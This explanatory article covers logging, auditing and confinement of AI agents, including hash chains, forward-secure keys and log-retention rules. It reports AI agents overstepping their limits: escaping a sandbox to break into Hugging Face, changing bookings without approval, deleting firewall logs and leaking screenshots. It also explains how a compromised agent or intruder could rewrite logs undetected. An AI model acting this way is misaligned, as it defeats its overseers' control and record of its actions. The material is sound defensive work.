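# Access logs, audits and confinement: detecting breaches of AI systems and limiting what they reach and put out

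## What are access logs and confinement, and why does an AI system need both?

An access log is a time-ordered record of who or what used a computing resource, with what permission and what result. Confinement means restricting what a program can reach and send out. Both ideas developed on the shared mainframes of the 1970s, which held the programs and data of many people who did not all trust each other. They matter again because companies now give AI systems access to databases, mail servers and source code, and those systems act on text that strangers have written.

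### A support agent and its records

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI system on its support desk. The system reads customers' tickets, queries a customer database and sends email. It is built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned in training (the model weights). A model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop with tools. The software gives the model a ticket and a list of available tools. The model writes a request, such as to look up an order, and the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes a reply to the customer. Each request is a tool call, and the record of everything the agent read, wrote and did is its transcript.

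The database identifies the agent only by its credential, a password, key or token that proves an identity to a computer system, so it cannot tell the agent from anyone who has copied the credential. The retailer runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain a program's actions, with openings for the ticket queue, the database and the mail server. Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress.

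A breach is unauthorised access to a system or data by anyone or anything, including the AI system itself. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case with no intruder, in which an assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal.

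Logging makes a record and auditing analyses it, though people often use the two words for the same activity. Bishop drew this distinction in *A Model of Security Monitoring*, using the example of a guard who logs people in and out of a secure building. At the end of the day, a clerk audits the record by crossing off everyone who both came and went, checking whether the people left over may be there at night, and calling the security office about anyone who may not. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a related distinction in its glossary. An *audit log* is a chronological record of system activities, while an *audit trail* must let someone reconstruct a sequence of events from start to result.

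The retailer needs records of who reaches the model: the customers who write to it, the staff who change its instructions, and anyone who opens the file of weights, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. It also needs records of the files, services and networks the model reaches. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, written for users of the US government's criteria for secure computers, made a similar distinction. In its example, an auditor should be able to find every time John used the system, every time anyone opened the nuclear reactor file, and every time John opened that file. An agent can be the user, as when it opens the database, or the thing used, as when an employee edits its instructions.

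Here are five invented lines from the retailer's logs. Real entries hold more fields.

```
3 Mar 10:26:43  support-agent  customer database   read 1 row        allowed
3 Mar 10:27:11  support-agent  mail server         sent 1 email      allowed
4 Mar 02:31:07  support-agent  customer database   read 41,800 rows  allowed
4 Mar 02:33:55  support-agent  outside file host   upload 9 MB       refused
4 Mar 03:05:18  m.lopez        model weights       copied 61 GB      allowed
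```

The 10:26 entry looks like ordinary work. It shows which account read the database and when, but not whether the row belonged to the customer who wrote the ticket. To check that, an auditor has to compare the entry with the transcript.

The email entry records that a message was sent, but not what it contained. That gap has already led to a data exposure at a Singapore food company. *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) reports that an employee tested AI-written mailing code by checking activity logs, without reading the test email. The code then sent marketing emails in batches of 1,000 with every address visible to the whole batch, exposing the addresses of more than 95,000 customers.

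At 02:31 the agent's account used a valid permission, but for a larger quantity than any ticket could need. Less than three minutes later it tried to send a large file to an outside host, and the sandbox blocked it. The block probably prevented a loss, and it was also the clearest of the five warnings. It does not show the cause, which could be a thief with the agent's credential, a ticket with hidden instructions, or a badly written tool.

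Only the 03:05 entry records access to the model. Lopez may have been making a backup, but somebody with Lopez's password would have left the same entry.

### Anderson's use of audit records

The proposal to search such records for intruders goes back to James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980). It was a consultant's report for a customer that the textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective* describes only as classified. The customer's mainframes already produced detailed records of each job, mainly for billing and other accounting. The security reports drawn from these records went mostly to data-processing staff and were useful mainly for spotting unauthorised access to files. James Anderson wanted to find actions that were "authorized but excessive", a description that fits the 02:31 entry.

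Anderson assumed that computer use has a normal range and that past records reveal it. The prototype grouped sessions in which a user had accessed the same set of files. For each group, it computed the mean and standard deviation of measures such as connection time and characters transferred, then reported any session with a measure more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. (Anderson calls this the five percent range, but in a normal distribution only about one percent of values fall outside it.) If the support agent reads an average of 3 rows per ticket, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the upper limit is 3 + 2.58 × 1.5, or about 7 rows.

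For time of day Anderson compared the number of logons in each hour of two days, A and B:

score = Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)², summed over the 24 hours

Five sample users scored 0, 8, 11, 41 and 107, and Anderson expected the top two to appear on the report. The measure fails for users who normally work at all hours, as Anderson concedes. A support agent that runs around the clock is one of them, so the row count in the 02:31 entry is informative but the hour is almost irrelevant.

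The report also ranks three kinds of insider by how hard they are to find. The masquerader, who works under someone else's identity, is the easiest, because the masquerader's activity is added to the real user's and the total should look abnormal. A legitimate user who misuses permissions is harder to find, and no satisfactory statistical test would catch a small misuse (Anderson's example is two extra records). The clandestine user is the hardest, having seized control of the machine and working below the level at which it makes records. At the retailer, the masquerader corresponds to a thief with the agent's key, the legitimate user to the agent itself acting on a bad instruction, and the clandestine user to an attacker who controls the server that writes the log.

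Anderson thought that nearly all the exceptions would turn out to be harmless, and that a security officer should look further only if they kept recurring. Research followed quickly, and SRI International, a Californian research institute, dates its work on audit trails from 1983. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, Denning restated the premise as a general hypothesis about abnormal patterns and built a real-time model on it.

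Logs can themselves expose sensitive information. Anderson warned that a log of failed logons could fill up with passwords that honest users had mistyped. An AI system's logs can expose more, because they may hold whole conversations. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that 302.ai, a service that resells access to many models, left more than 144,000 chat logs in publicly readable storage, including those of a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. When TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* appeared, it was still not known whether anyone else had viewed or copied the files, which a complete access log for the storage would show.

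### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a program, the customer, that calls another program, the service, which belongs to somebody else. The customer has to give the service confidential data to work on. If the service does the work badly, the customer has the wrong answer as evidence, but there is generally no sign if it passes the data to the service's owner. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it cannot pass the data on.

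The retailer corresponds to Lampson's customer, and the agent to the service. In Lampson's setting, the danger was that the service would leak data to its owner. An agent can also leak data to a stranger, because the model may follow instructions contained in a ticket (prompt injection).

Lampson divided the ways a service can leak data into three groups. One group, storage channels, consists of places where the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a file. Some are hard to recognise as storage. For example, on a system that forbids reading and writing a file at the same time, a service with permission only to read can hold a file open or leave it closed. Another program can detect which by trying to write to the file, and each attempt conveys one bit.

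Legitimate channels carry messages that have to go out anyway. Lampson's example is a service's bill, whose exact amount can encode something about the customer's data. The agent's email is the modern equivalent, and it can carry far more information.

Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a service can send information by varying how much it computes and uses the disk. This changes the speed of the whole machine, which a program running alongside can measure. The channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson noted that information theory supplies codes that can get a message through as long as the effect is not zero.

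Total isolation would stop all of this, because the program would keep no memory between calls and call no other program. Lampson thought it impractical, and it is unworkable for the support agent, whose job is to query the database and send mail. Confinement without total isolation requires that any untrusted program the confined program calls also be confined. For the agent, this includes every untrusted tool. The caller must also determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, a principle Lampson named masking. For the bill, the customer would compute the amount from published specifications, and the service could refuse the job. The supervisor (the core of the operating system) must then enforce the caller's choices, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic.

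If that is impractical, an operator can accept some leakage and limit its rate. For example, if an agent can only choose from 16 fixed email texts, each choice carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. 500 emails then carry at most 2,000 bits, about as much as 250 characters of plain text, not counting what their timing and recipients might convey. By contrast, one free-text email can hold a customer's entire record. But limiting leakage to a few bits does not guarantee that the harm will be small. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that capable agents could use whatever capacity remains to leak the most damaging fact, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis.

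Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Current work proves narrower claims. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby and Gordon (2026) attached a label to every value that an agent program handles, carried the labels through each step of computation, and gave a machine-checked proof that information cannot flow where the labels forbid it. Their theorem is "termination-insensitive", meaning that it does not cover what an observer could learn from whether the program ever finishes, which is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described.

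### How the measures depend on one another

The retailer cannot rely on records alone, because Lampson's leak may leave no trace and Anderson's clandestine user can suppress one. It cannot rely on barriers alone either. Lunt (1988) argued in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection* that closing every loophole is infeasible and that no combination of technologies prevents legitimate users from abusing their authority. Barriers failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face could afterwards reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026).

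Confinement makes the records easier to interpret. Anderson needed weeks of history to establish what was normal for a user. If the retailer's agent may contact only three services, an attempt to contact a fourth stands out on the first day. An agent with open internet access produces no such log entry, because every destination is permitted. Confinement also protects the records. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, includes a scenario in which an agent with broad write access installs a security patch and also deletes the firewall logs, because the same request included that instruction. The agencies advise isolating agents where they cannot write to logs.

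Logs in turn show where the confinement is too loose. The 02:31 query went through because the agent's permission covered the whole customer table, although its work needed only one row at a time. But somebody has to check the logs. OpenAI's agents probed Hugging Face on 13 May, two months before the larger break-in. OpenAI missed this, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* credits an independent researcher with discovering it. Breaches are also harder to spot when the identity is genuine. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker works through a trusted agent, which makes the audit logs look legitimate and delays detection.

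Output limits matter because of that delay. The same guidance warns that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. If an alert goes off at 02:30 and nobody reads it until 09:00, an agent that sends one email a second will have sent 23,400 by then, while a cap of 20 an hour would have held it to 130. Limits on reach are not a substitute, because an answer can cause harm even when the agent has no special access. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an incident at Meta in which an agent gave a response on an internal forum without permission. An employee acted on it, and for more than two hours engineers could see large amounts of data they had no authority to see. Meta said that no user data was mishandled.

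A system's outputs can also return as its inputs, either directly or through other systems. This is called a feedback loop. The support agent enters one whenever its email triggers a customer's out-of-office message. The message opens a ticket, the agent replies, and the reply triggers another message. Whether such a disturbance dies out or grows depends on the loop gain, the factor by which each round multiplies it. Loops can also run through stored instructions. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* covers the security firm Glow's finding that coding agents had been placing private screenshots in public repositories so that reviewers could see them. In one case, agents turned the workaround into a "skill", a reusable set of instructions, and after a while many of them were following it on every development ticket. Some loops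 protect the system. Bishop calls an audit responsive when its result changes the system, and gives the example of a login screen that imposes a longer wait after each failed attempt.

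## What should be recorded, and for how long?

The retailer could not tell from its log whether a thief, a ticket with hidden instructions, or a badly written tool caused the 02:31 query and the blocked upload. To find out, it needs records from several layers of its system, because each layer records only what passes through it. It must also keep those records long enough for an investigator to use them.

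### What each layer shows

The identity system, which checks passwords and keys, logs when the agent's account logged on, from what network address and with which permissions. A logon from a home broadband address just before 02:31 would point to a thief. A logon from the retailer's own server would be less conclusive, because an intruder who controlled that server would have the same address. The log records nothing after the permission check, so it shows that the account could read the customer table but not which rows it read.

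Network logs record the two ends of a connection, the time and the number of bytes. They rarely show the content, because most software now encrypts its traffic, so the 9 MB upload could have been customer records or a harmless diagnostic file. They are also little help when data leaves through a permitted service, since an email containing a stolen record looks like any other connection to the mail server. However, they cover tools the company never set up. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends matching network logs against the AI services' own logs, partly to find staff who use AI services without approval.

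A machine's operating system can log each program that starts, the account it runs under, the program that started it and the files it opens. If something compressed a large file at 02:32, this host log would show it, but not the ticket that led to it. Some machines keep hardly any such records. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes espionage groups that deliberately establish themselves on routers and similar devices, which have little storage and cannot run ordinary security software.

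Cloud providers log administrative actions, such as creating a machine or changing a permission. Many companies run their agents in containers, which are packages that hold a program and the files it needs. The container platform's log shows when somebody started the support agent and from which package, but not what the agent did inside the container. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, therefore pairs a service that logs calls to the cloud's own controls with one that captures the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

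The software that runs the model in a loop writes the tool-call log, which connects each request to its result, for example a query to the 41,800 rows that came back. But if a tool runs scripts, the log may hold a single line ("ran script") for thousands of file reads that only the host log lists. A thief who uses the agent's key from another machine bypasses this software, so a query that appears in the database's log but not in the tool-call log is good evidence of a stolen key.

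Hidden instructions in a ticket would appear in the record of the model's inputs. The text that reaches the model can differ from what the customer wrote, because other software may trim it or add to it. *Input threats*, by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists preprocessing steps, the model version and any filtering of the reply among the things to log. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, that AI systems can respond differently to the same input. An investigator therefore cannot count on recovering a lost reply by running the ticket again. The model's output also doesn't prove what happened. The model may say it deleted a file when it didn't, and the reason it gives for an action may not be what produced the action.

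The storage system keeps its own log of access to the weights, which shows that Lopez's account copied 61 GB at 03:05. Such a copy can be hard to spot among ordinary reads, because every server that runs the model has to load the same file, so the destination is a better clue than the read itself. This log doesn't include copies made from a backup or a disk snapshot, but those should appear among the cloud's administrative actions. An outsider can also imitate a model without touching its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them (distillation). Only the records of inputs and outputs would contain signs of that.

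Someone then has to match these records to one another, and Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the unsolved problems in monitoring. Timestamps alone are unreliable for this. If two machines' clocks differ by two seconds and the agents make 50 queries a second, about 100 database entries could match one request from a model. The usual remedy is to give each request an identifier that every layer copies into its own record.

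### One tool call, field by field

The retailer's log for 3 March had a one-line entry for an ordinary lookup at 10:26. A fuller record of the same tool call might look like this:

```
time           3 Mar 10:26:43.218 UTC
event          e-40292
parent event   e-40291  (the model's request for this lookup)
session        s-7714  (ticket 58213)
agent          support-agent, instance 17, version 2.1
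on behalf of   customer 20417, logged in through the website
credential     key ending 9f2c, issued to instance 17 at 10:26:02
resource       customer database, orders table, order 88120
action         read
result         allowed; succeeded
size           1 row, 412 bytes
```

An auditor can use this record to check whether order 88120 belongs to customer 20417 without reading the conversation. The "on behalf of" field includes how the customer proved their identity, because anyone can type someone else's name into a ticket.

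The result has two parts because a system can permit an action that then fails. Successes need recording as much as failures do, and AWS warns against logging only errors. In the 02:31 entry, for example, the database allowed the query and the query worked, so an error log would have held only the blocked upload. The version number lets an investigator check whether odd behaviour began with a software update.

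The parent event is the most useful field for explaining that query. An investigator starts from the database entry and looks up the event that caused it, then that event's parent, and so on. If this leads to a ticket that arrived at 02:29 and contains instructions to export the customer table, the cause is prompt injection. If it leads to a scheduled job, that suggests a faulty tool. If the entry has no parent, somebody probably used the key from outside.

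This works only if the software around the agent fills in the fields. An agent that writes its own entries could omit or falsify fields because of an instruction it had read. Its timestamps could be wrong for the same reason, and the remedy is to compare them with those of the services it called.

### Shared credentials

Suppose the retailer runs 40 copies of the agent and gives them all the same key. The database then records the same account and key for every query. If 12 copies were working at 02:31, the auditor has to search 12 transcripts for the query. If none contains it, either a transcript is incomplete or somebody else had the key, and the suspects include everyone who could read the configuration file where the retailer stored the key.

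With a key for each copy, the entry points to one transcript. If the query is missing from that transcript, the retailer knows which key to investigate. It can also cancel that key and leave the other 39 agents running, whereas cancelling a shared key shuts down the support desk. (OpenAI's research environment also had a shared credential, which comes up again in the account of the Hugging Face break-in.)

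Shared tools can cause the same problem even if every agent has its own key. Many companies put a tool server between their agents and the database, and if the server logs on with its own account, the database records only the server. The defence is delegated access, in which the tool takes on the identity, permissions and restrictions of the agent that called it. This advice appears on PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces entries from ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Delegated access also stops an agent with few permissions from using a tool's wider ones.

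Someone must issue, renew and cancel separate keys, although software can do most of this work by using keys that expire after a few minutes. Separate keys also identify only the agent. When an agent follows instructions in a stranger's ticket, the database entry correctly identifies the agent, but the retailer still needs the parent event and the customer field to find the stranger.

### Formats and guidance

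These records have no agreed format. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 and found that best practices, tested methods and even shared terminology were still at an early stage.

The most detailed proposal is *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, but they are not standards themselves. Individuals can submit them, as Sharif did, and they lapse after at most six months unless someone renews or replaces them. This version was due to expire on 29 September 2026.

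Sharif's format has 11 mandatory fields. They include the time, the session, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome, and a hash of the previous record (a short code computed from its data), which helps expose later changes to that record. The seven action types are tool calls, tool responses, decisions, errors, starts and stops, handoffs to another agent, and referrals to a person. A "trust level" from L0 to L4 records how well the agent's identity has been established.

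The format would leave some gaps in the record of the 02:31 query. It has no dedicated field for the person on whose behalf the agent acts. It can record the kind of credential, such as an API key, but has no field for which key. The size of a tool's response is optional. Unlike the parent field in the retailer's record, the format's parent field refers to the preceding entry in the session, which may not be the cause, though a separate field connects each tool response to its call. An operator could add the missing details, but two companies following the draft might add them differently.

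OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools share, is better for recording what caused an event. Each operation in its traces can include the identifier of the operation that triggered it, even if the two ran on different machines. Its conventions for generative AI add common names for details such as the model, the tool and the amount of text processed. These conventions were developed mainly for debugging and performance, and they leave out prompts and replies unless the operator chooses to include them.

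Other guidance lists what to record but doesn't specify a format. According to PromptRiskDB, the ATLAS entry on logging calls for recording a model's inputs and outputs and, for agents, the intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. AWS suggests a small set of searchable fields, including the agent's reason for each decision and a trace identifier that connects related events. The agent's reason is useful as a clue, subject to the caution above about stated reasons.

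RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, part of the US research institute's AI security tool, gives less detail. It refers readers to NIST guidance and more than a dozen monitoring products, and several of the challenges it lists concern business performance, such as linking an agent's output to cost savings or sales leads. A company that bought a product to measure business performance could have charts of its agents' response times and still not know whose key was used to read the customer table. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring by purpose into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

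### How long intrusions go unnoticed

Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its discovery. Kutscher puts the median for Mandiant's 2025 investigations at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Intruders using a backdoor named BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. These figures probably understate how long intruders stay, because they leave out break-ins that nobody discovered.

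If a company deletes every record after a fixed period, the gap on the day of discovery is simple to calculate:

missing days = dwell time − retention period (or zero, if the result is negative)

| Records kept for | Missing from a 14-day intrusion | Missing from a 122-day intrusion | Missing from a 400-day intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 | 115 | 393 |
| 30 days | 0 | 92 | 370 |
| 90 days | 0 | 32 | 310 |
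| 180 days | 0 | 0 | 220 |
| 365 days | 0 | 0 | 35 |

When an intrusion lasts longer than the log retention period, the missing logs are always the earliest, which show how the intruder got in. Kutscher makes this point about the common policy of keeping logs for 90 days, under which investigators can't see the entry point or full extent of the longest intrusions.

Records need to be kept for longer than an intrusion lasts, because an investigator needs some ordinary activity from before the break-in for comparison, and the system keeps deleting old records after discovery until somebody stops it. If the investigator needs 30 days of earlier activity and deletion stops two weeks after discovery, a 122-day intrusion requires 122 + 30 + 14 = 166 days of records. Six months of retention just covers that.

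Default retention periods are often much shorter. Microsoft warns that its log store keeps data for 30 days by default, so evidence from three months earlier would no longer exist. It recommends keeping security data readily searchable for 90 to 180 days and allows up to 12 years in total, with cheaper storage for older records. AWS divides logs by purpose: 7 to 14 days for debugging, 30 to 90 days for operations, and one to seven years for compliance. It assigns incident investigation to the operational logs, which even at 90 days would lack the first month of a typical espionage case. Sharif's draft recommends at least six months for ordinary systems and 12 for high-risk ones.

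Storage costs need not stop a company from keeping the basic records longer. If the retailer handles 2,000 tickets a day with eight tool calls each, and the record of each call takes 1 KB, a year's records come to about 6 GB. Transcripts at 60 KB a ticket would take about 44 GB. Both amounts are small by commercial standards, although storage would be a significant expense for a company with millions of conversations a day. For the retailer, the content of the transcripts is a stronger reason than storage costs to delete them sooner.

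### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and biometric identification, and safety-related AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. A support agent that looks up orders would not normally be classed as high-risk.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider (the company that develops or sells it) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor it. The article does not list finding intruders as a purpose. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act does not generally specify what data to record, so this depends on the system's purpose and a risk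 assessment. The exception is remote biometric identification, for which logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 sets the retention period that Article 12 lacks. Providers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change the period. Providers and deployers each have to keep only the logs under their control. If a vendor holds the transcripts and its customer holds the database log, an investigator needs both, so the contract between the two companies should provide for access.

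None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for those under Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. This amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first deadline. It did not rewrite Articles 12, 19 or 26. Sharif's draft predates it and still gives August 2026 as the start. (The draft also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12.)

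Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit some requirements for certain Annex I products where other EU law gives equivalent protection. The Commission can limit the requirements in Articles 12 and 19 in this way, but not the deployer's duty in Article 26.

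The EU's AI Office can now order companies it supervises to retain data that it needs to assess compliance, but such an order cannot bring back records that a 30-day retention setting has already deleted.

### The DeepSeek exposure and the privacy of logs

In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Within minutes they found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys for DeepSeek's services and details of its internal systems. DeepSeek promptly closed off access after Wiz alerted it, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January (Fortune, 2025). Wiz did not report whether anyone else had found the database first.

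The oldest entries dated from 6 January, so the table covered little more than three weeks, and a 30-day deletion rule would have removed nothing. Anyone who copied one of the keys might also have been able to act under DeepSeek's identity, and those actions would then have been logged as DeepSeek's. An intruder also had full control of the database and could have changed the records as well as read them.

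One remedy is redaction, which removes names, addresses and keys. AWS advises doing this before the data reaches the log, because everyone with access to the log can see any personal data in it. A filter that catches 99% of secrets still misses 200 if 20,000 entries contain one. Redaction also removes evidence. If the retailer deletes customer numbers from its tool-call records, an auditor can no longer check whether the agent opened the right customer's order, and after a breach the retailer may not know whom to notify.

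A company can instead replace each customer number with a code. Sharif's draft similarly stores only hashes of whole inputs and outputs. An investigator who has a copy of a suspicious ticket can compute its hash and confirm that the agent received it, but cannot recover an unknown ticket from its hash. Short values are less safe. There are only 100,000 five-digit customer numbers, so a laptop can hash them all in about a second and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret, because nobody can test guesses without it. Each customer's code stays the same, so an auditor can see that 50 queries targeted one customer's record and ask the key's holder for the name only if necessary.

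Sharif's draft requires a company to store any raw content it retains in a separate system with its own access controls, linked to the audit record by an identifier. If the company encrypts that content and keeps the key elsewhere, a leak like DeepSeek's would expose times and actions but not conversations. The company can also keep the two for different periods, such as a year for the records and 30 days for the transcripts. With those periods, if the retailer discovers the 02:31 query after 122 days, it will know which agent read 41,800 rows and which ticket it was working on, but the text of the ticket will be gone. When someone requests deletion, Sharif's draft has the company replace the record with a marker that keeps its time, identifier and type of action and gives the reason for deletion, so an investigator can tell that a tool call took place but not what it involved.

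The remaining measure is to log access to the logs. This removes no evidence, and it can expose an employee who browses customers' conversations. For DeepSeek, as for 302.ai, it could have shown whether strangers read the data, but only if the access records were outside the exposed database. However, it reveals misuse only afterwards, and an intruder who can read the access log will learn which events the investigators have been examining. The people who run the main log store should therefore not control the access log.

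## How can anyone tell that a log has not been altered?

An intruder who controlled the retailer's log server could change "41,800 rows" in the 02:31 entry to "4 rows", or delete the line. An agent that writes its own log could leave the query out. Cryptography can expose most changes to existing entries, but detecting that an entry was never written requires a second record from a different source.

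### The hash chain

A hash can serve as a fingerprint of a piece of data, because the same data always give the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function with 32-byte fingerprints, is designed so that nobody can find two pieces of data that share one. In a hash chain, the logging software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

Fᵢ = H(Fᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces of data before hashing them.

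A toy function makes the arithmetic easy to follow: multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. Starting from 000, three of the retailer's entries give:

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 10:26, read 1 row | 31 × 0 + 1 = 1 | 001 |
| 02:31, read 41,800 rows | 31 × 1 + 41,800 = 41,831 | 831 |
| 02:33, upload 9 MB (refused) | 31 × 831 + 9 = 25,770 | 770 |

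Suppose an intruder changes 41,800 to 4. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets 31 × 1 + 4 = 35 for that entry, which doesn't match the stored 831. The intruder can overwrite 831 with 035, but then the upload entry comes out as 31 × 35 + 9 = 1,094, or 094, instead of 770. (The toy function is useless for real security. Changing 41,800 to 800 would leave every fingerprint the same.)

A hash chain gives the least protection at the end of a log. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) altered a simulated agent log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain detected every swap of neighbouring entries and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed the change to the last entry because no later fingerprint depended on that entry. For the same reason, an intruder can cut off the end of a log and leave a shorter chain that is still valid.

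An intruder can also correct every fingerprint that no longer matches. In the example, this means replacing 831 with 035 and 770 with 094, after which the whole chain verifies. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten internally consistent alternative histories of this kind, and checking the chain alone detected none of them. Signatures help only if the intruder lacks the signing key. The optional signatures in Sharif's draft use the agent's own key, so someone who had taken over the agent could also sign the altered log.

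### Keys that the machine erases

A machine can protect what it wrote before a break-in by changing its secret key after every entry. Bellare and Yee applied this idea to access logs in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001), work that dates back to 1998. Schneier and Kelsey built a complete logging scheme around it in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*.

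In their scheme, the log server starts with a key A₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the current key to compute a tag for each entry's fingerprint, and nobody can compute a valid tag without that key. The server then hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old one:

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Because nobody can run a hash backwards, an intruder who breaks in after entry 500 and finds A₅₀₁ can compute A₅₀₂ and all later keys, but not A₅₀₀. The intruder can add false entries from then on, but cannot edit an older entry and give it a valid tag. The trusted machine can derive every key from A₀ and check all the tags. The server also encrypts each entry with a key derived from that entry's secret, so the intruder can't read the older entries either.

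However, the intruder can still delete the newest entries, which are the most likely to show the break-in. Ma and Tsudik point out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that the remaining tags are all valid, so the trusted machine will notice the loss only if it knows how many entries to expect. They propose folding each new tag into a single combined tag and erasing the separate ones. To hide the removal of the last 20 entries, an intruder would need the combined tag from 20 entries earlier, which no longer exists. However, checking one entry then requires checking the whole log. They also describe an extension that keeps the separate tags safely.

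Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that are often offline. They note that a machine with a constant, reliable connection can send each entry to the trusted machine as soon as the entry is written. This would suit the retailer, whose servers are always online, and erasing keys would still protect entries waiting to be sent during an outage. Cryptography can only reveal deletions, and preventing them requires storage that physically cannot be overwritten.

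### Fingerprints held by outsiders

The retailer could also give its latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its accountants. If they receive 770 at 02:35 and an intruder rebuilds the chain an hour later, the log will end in 094 and the accountants can see that it has changed. They need only this number, not any customer data, because it depends on every earlier entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, relies on this check and warns that if someone with full privileges rewrites the entire log, only an outside copy of the fingerprint will reveal it.

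The intruder can still rewrite anything recorded since the last deposit, so deposits should be frequent. Bindschaedler and colleagues published one fingerprint per 100 events on a public blockchain, where nobody can replace it unnoticed. They estimated the cost per 100,000 events at $2.30 on a low-fee network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. The retailer's agents make 16,000 tool calls a day, so the retailer would publish a fingerprint about every nine minutes and pay about $134 a year on the low-fee network. It probably doesn't need a blockchain, because Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party, and consider a chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits.

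Somebody also has to check the deposited fingerprints. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, argue that a log's operator who knows that nobody will audit a fingerprint can safely tamper with the entries behind it. A dishonest operator could also show one version of the log to the accountants and another to a regulator. Each version would pass its own checks, so the accountants and the regulator need to compare fingerprints.

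### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to audit because an auditor who holds only the latest fingerprint must work through every later entry to check an old one. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. The software hashes each entry, then hashes each pair of neighbouring fingerprints together, and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint, the root, remains.

To prove that an entry is in the log, the log server supplies the entry and the fingerprint it was paired with at each level. The auditor recomputes the path to the top and compares the result with the root. A log of eight entries has three levels of pairing, so the proof contains three fingerprints. Since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds one more fingerprint. Crosby and Wallach's prototype proved membership in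 a log of 80 million events with about 3,100 bytes. They calculated that with a hash chain, the proof would need 40 million hashes on average.

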